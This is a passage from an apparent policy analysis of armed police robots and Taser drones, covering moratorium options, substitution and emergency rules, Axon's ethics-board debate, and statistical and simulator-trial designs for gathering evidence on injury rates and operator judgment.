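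The moratorium could be hard to end. Research could deal with the second reason, but only lawmakers and courts can change officers' legal protection, and they may not do so for decades. Without a deadline, the pause could become a permanent ban that nobody voted for, and police would gain none of the experience that might justify lifting it. Supporters can answer that much of the missing research does not require police to use an armed robot on anyone. That is true of research on operators' judgment, but less true of research on whether robots would replace guns. Whether robots would replace guns is probably the question that matters most to lawmakers, but none of the task force's six jobs directly includes it.

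Isaacs told Governing that "the evidence isn't there" yet for armed robots, but that his team does not rule them out forever. Supporters of the moratorium should be willing to end it if experiments show that remote operators make fewer wrongful decisions than officers at the scene, and if lawmakers have fixed the gaps in accountability. They should support a ban if operators do clearly worse even with good equipment.

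### Rules for places that will not wait

Isaacs and colleagues also suggest rules for places that allow robotic force anyway, though they stress that they do not recommend it. The rules include duties to de-escalate, a supervisor's lockout and public reviews. Lawmakers might also permit robotic force only when it replaces lethal force with something less lethal, they suggest.

The most important of these rules is that police may use the robot's weapon only as a substitute for shooting someone, because it turns the main argument for the weapons into a condition for using them. It is also the hardest to enforce, because nobody can observe what officers would have done without the robot. A department might claim substitution whenever officers could lawfully have shot someone. But officers often don't shoot when the law would allow it, so under that standard police could use a robot's Taser many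 times without preventing a shooting.

A stricter rule would allow the robot to be used only when an officer was about to shoot. Before unlocking the weapon, the supervisor could record which officer would otherwise fire, at whom, and why the shot could not wait. A supervisor might exaggerate, but reviewers could compare the records with the department's history. If a department that usually shot two people a year claimed that the robot had replaced an officer's shot 30 times in its first year, it would almost certainly be using the robot in cases where officers would not have fired.

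### Allow it only in extreme emergencies

William Scott, San Francisco's police chief in 2022, said his officers needed "the option to be able to save lives" in a mass killing, according to Fortune (2022). The ACLU accepted in 2016 that police might be justified in killing with a ground robot in some extraordinary situations, although it supported a ban on armed drones. The main argument for allowing armed robots is that police will improvise in a bad enough emergency whether or not they have a plan, as they did in Dallas. A rule written beforehand can specify who approves the weapon, which payload the robot carries and when police may not use it.

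Even some tactical experts doubt that police would often need this option. A former head of a tactical officers' group told Fortune that there are often better choices when police need lethal force, because bombs can damage buildings and hurt other people. Los Angeles police had no armed robots or drones, and one of their tactical lieutenants said they would "cross that bridge when we come to it". Police may also gradually stretch the word "emergency" to cover any armed man who refuses to come out.

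Supporters can reply that an emergency rule is meant to be used rarely, and that lawmakers can define the emergency narrowly. The law could allow an armed robot only when someone is killing people or about to, and neither an officer nor an unarmed robot can stop that person in time.

Researchers could study past sieges and mass shootings to estimate how often an armed robot could have arrived in time and saved someone whom nothing else could. A panel of tactical officers and critics of armed robots would review each case minute by minute, using only what police knew at the time. If the panel found almost no such cases among several hundred, supporters of armed robots should accept that the option is not worth the risk of misuse. If it found a dozen, supporters of a ban would have to explain why avoiding that risk justifies those deaths.

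### Allow less-lethal weapons more widely

Governor Newsom of California took this position when he defended the use of robots against barricaded suspects. The most careful case for it comes from the four members of Axon's ethics board who voted for a trial of Taser drones; eight voted against. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) explains that the board considered only one use of the drones, against an armed person whom officers could not safely approach. The Taser 7, the handheld model the board considered, had a maximum range of 25 feet, so officers in that situation often relied on guns.

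The board designed the trial before voting on it. Operators would have to be at the scene and, unless it was too dangerous, able to see both the drone and the suspect directly. They would have to try to de-escalate first unless the suspect was an imminent threat to others. The police would need permission from elected lawmakers and would have to publish video of every incident. The four members thought these safeguards were good enough, given that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year.

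Simple arithmetic helps their case. Suppose a Taser drone seriously injures three people in every 100 uses, and that in most of those uses officers would otherwise have used no force. If four of the 100 uses replaced shootings that would have killed or seriously injured three people in total, the drone would prevent as much serious harm as it caused. If ten uses replaced such shootings, it would prevent far more than it caused. If none did, the drone would only have added three serious injuries.

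The eight members who voted no also took the possible benefit seriously, but they doubted that real departments would follow the rules. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and a fired officer can often find work at another one. In Florida, a study found that just under 1,100 previously fired officers were working for police agencies in an average year. The board also noted that the benefit depends on the country. Police in England and Wales killed three people in the most recent year it considered, so a Taser drone could replace almost no shootings there.

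Research on handheld Tasers gives some support to both sides. Friedman and colleagues report a review that found only three studies that could support conclusions about cause and effect. In Chicago, total use of force rose by 10 per cent and shootings did not fall. In Britain, officers used force 23 per cent more often on shifts with Tasers, but the study did not randomise which officers carried them, and more aggressive officers may have volunteered first. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but only in training scenarios with no real danger.

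Supporters can point out that a drone might reach an armed person whom an officer with a handheld Taser cannot safely approach. They can also cite Ba and Grogger's finding that Chicago officers used Tasers in place of other kinds of force more often after retraining. They should change their minds if several departments adopted armed drones, total force rose compared with similar departments without them, and shootings did not fall.

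The U.S. Senate's *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* would collect some evidence, but its design makes a negative result unlikely to matter. The bill, which Senator Jim Justice introduced in April, would have the FAA run a pilot programme on drones with "nonlethal" weapons for use against active shooters. The programme would have to assess how well the drones work indoors and how much safer officers are at a greater distance. The bill does not specifically require it to count bystander injuries, mistaken targets or changes in the total amount of force.

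Within 60 days of reporting the results, whatever they were, the FAA would have to start writing the rules Congress requires for approving such drones. It could still refuse individual applications. Senator Jim Justice's office says the drones would protect officers "without ever needing to use deadly force", which is one of the claims a pilot program should test.

### Why there is so little evidence

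Police have used armed robots so rarely that most departments have no experience with them. Police also choose when to send one, so a simple comparison of incidents with and without robots would mislead. They probably send robots to longer and more dangerous standoffs, which could make the robots look harmful even if they helped. Or they might send them mainly when the person is already contained, which would make the robots look safer than they are. Researchers can't remove this bias by randomly assigning real hostage-takers to a robot or a team of officers.

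Companies have some of the relevant information but don't have to share it. Members of Axon's ethics board had signed non-disclosure agreements covering unreleased products, so their report uses only what the company had already made public. The Policing Project wants manufacturers to support any safety claims in their marketing with data, and wants independent testing of robots that work near people.

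Even the records on ordinary less-lethal weapons are hard to compare. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 articles on real police incidents. The share of people injured after an electroshock weapon was used ranged from 0 to 75.6 per cent, with an average of 24.5 per cent after giving larger studies more weight. Some of this variation comes from definitions. Two articles explicitly excluded the small wounds made by the darts, and most did not make clear whether they counted them. Only two gave adequate figures for the numbers of incidents, people and uses of force by police. If police departments recorded robotic force as inconsistently, combining their figures would enlarge the sample without making the injury rate any clearer.

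### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a department uses a robot's weapon 100 times and seriously injures nobody. If each use carries the same risk p and the uses are independent, the chance of a clean record over n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that seeing no injuries does not show that a treatment causes none.

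| Uses with no serious injury | Highest injury rate still consistent with the record |
|---|---|
| 14 | About 19% |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |

A hundred uses without a serious injury are therefore still consistent with a serious injury rate of up to about 3 per cent. A weapon that seriously injured one person in 50 would have a 13 per cent chance of causing no serious injuries in 100 uses. Lowering the upper bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 uses without a serious injury. If one of those 300 causes a serious injury, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent, and police would need about 470 uses in total, with no further serious injury, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

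San Francisco's police used a throwable robot seven times in 2025. Even if they had fired a weapon each time, they would need about 43 years at that rate to reach 300 uses. Departments would have to pool their records, report every use and count injuries in the same way. The uses would also have to be reasonably independent of one another. Thirty uses by one skilled operator in similar rooms provide little evidence of how a beginner would perform in a crowded apartment.

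Demonstrations on mannequins add nothing to n, the sample size for estimating the risk of injury, because a mannequin cannot have a heart attack, lose an eye or suffer a brain injury when it falls. The tests would record no injuries even if the weapon were extremely dangerous. A mannequin also can't surrender, run or turn out to be the wrong person. Engineers can still use mannequins to test reliability. If a weapon fires at one 300 times without a misfire, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the misfire rate under those conditions. A mannequin with sensors can measure how hard a drone hits, but researchers would still have to work out what that blow would do to a teenager.

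Tests on volunteers are better, but they can also reassure people too easily. Kunz, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*, studied the Taser 10 partly because police using a drone might have to keep shocking someone until officers arrived. Fourteen people on an Axon training course received shocks lasting 20 to 30 seconds, instead of the usual five. The researchers found no complications apart from minor bleeding, but with only 14 people, the results are consistent with a complication rate of up to 19 per cent.

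Kunz and colleagues argue that their small sample matters less because electrical tests vary little. That may be true of burns at the dart, which they were studying. But they placed the darts by hand, so the experiment did not test a dart fired from a moving drone. It also had no group that received a five-second shock, which weakens the paper's conclusion that the longer shock carried no higher risk to the skin and tissue.

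The people police shock may also be much less healthy than volunteers. *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* describes a Reuters database of deaths, including 163 in which an autopsy report listed the weapon as a cause or contributing factor. Many of the people who died had taken drugs. In the medical literature, possible links to deaths mostly involved long or repeated shocks to people who had used drugs or had heart disease, so drones that shock people for longer need particular care.

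Approval should not require zero injuries, because a robot's weapon could injure people fairly often and still be an improvement if it replaced something worse. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) reports that civilians are injured in about 40 to 50 per cent of incidents in which American police use force.

### Testing judgment without hurting anyone

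Researchers could learn a lot about operators from a randomised simulator trial. They would build a few rooms and a corridor, hire actors, and randomly assign police officers to work either at the scene or through a robot. Both groups would face the same scripted events with the same imitation weapon, so that researchers did not mistake an effect of the weapon for an effect of distance. Harmless plastic pellets could make the danger feel real for the officers at the scene, as in the earlier experiments on fear.

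A third group would also work remotely, but with a wide, clear picture and almost no delay. If this group did much better than the ordinary operators, police would know that the equipment was causing many of the mistakes. If both remote groups fired too readily, better cameras would probably not solve the problem.

Some actors would attack, while others would surrender, hold a phone, walk through by accident or play an armed plainclothes officer. In many events, the right choice would be to wait. Experts would agree on acceptable responses before the trial, and assessors would score the decisions without knowing which group each officer was in.

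| Outcome | What to count | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful force | Shots at people who had surrendered, posed no threat or were bystanders | Someone who never fires gets a perfect score |
| Missed threats | Attacks that the officer could have stopped but did not | Someone who always fires may get a perfect score |
| Time to decide | Seconds from the first clear sign of attack or surrender to the decision | Waiting is good in a standoff but bad when hostages are dying |
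| Use of alternatives | Warnings, questions, retreat or waiting before any force | Talking can delay a rescue |

The trial would need about 550 decisions about surrendering suspects in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between frightened and safe officers in the pellet experiment (18 per cent against 12 per cent). If each officer faced ten such suspects, each group would need 55 officers, or around 100 if an officer's decisions tended to be alike. A large police force or a few smaller ones could provide that many.

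Researchers could also study real incidents without arming anything, because police already have recordings from thousands of unarmed drone flights. They could take every flight in which a caller had reported a weapon, stop the video before it became clear whether the person was armed, and ask operators who did not know the outcome whether they would fire. The man with the lighter in Chula Vista would be a good test. The researchers would need all the recordings, not just those that reflect well on the department, so departments that delete their video could not take part.

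Neither study would show how often police would send out armed robots once they owned them, or whether the robots would replace guns. Officers may also behave better in a simulator than on the street. Answering those questions would require real use, which lawmakers should consider only if operators had done at least as well as officers at the scene. Departments that volunteered could then receive the weapons in random order, under the substitution limit, so researchers could compare departments that had them with those still waiting. An independent board would need the power to stop the trial early, for instance if total force rose sharply or an operator shot someone who had surrendered.
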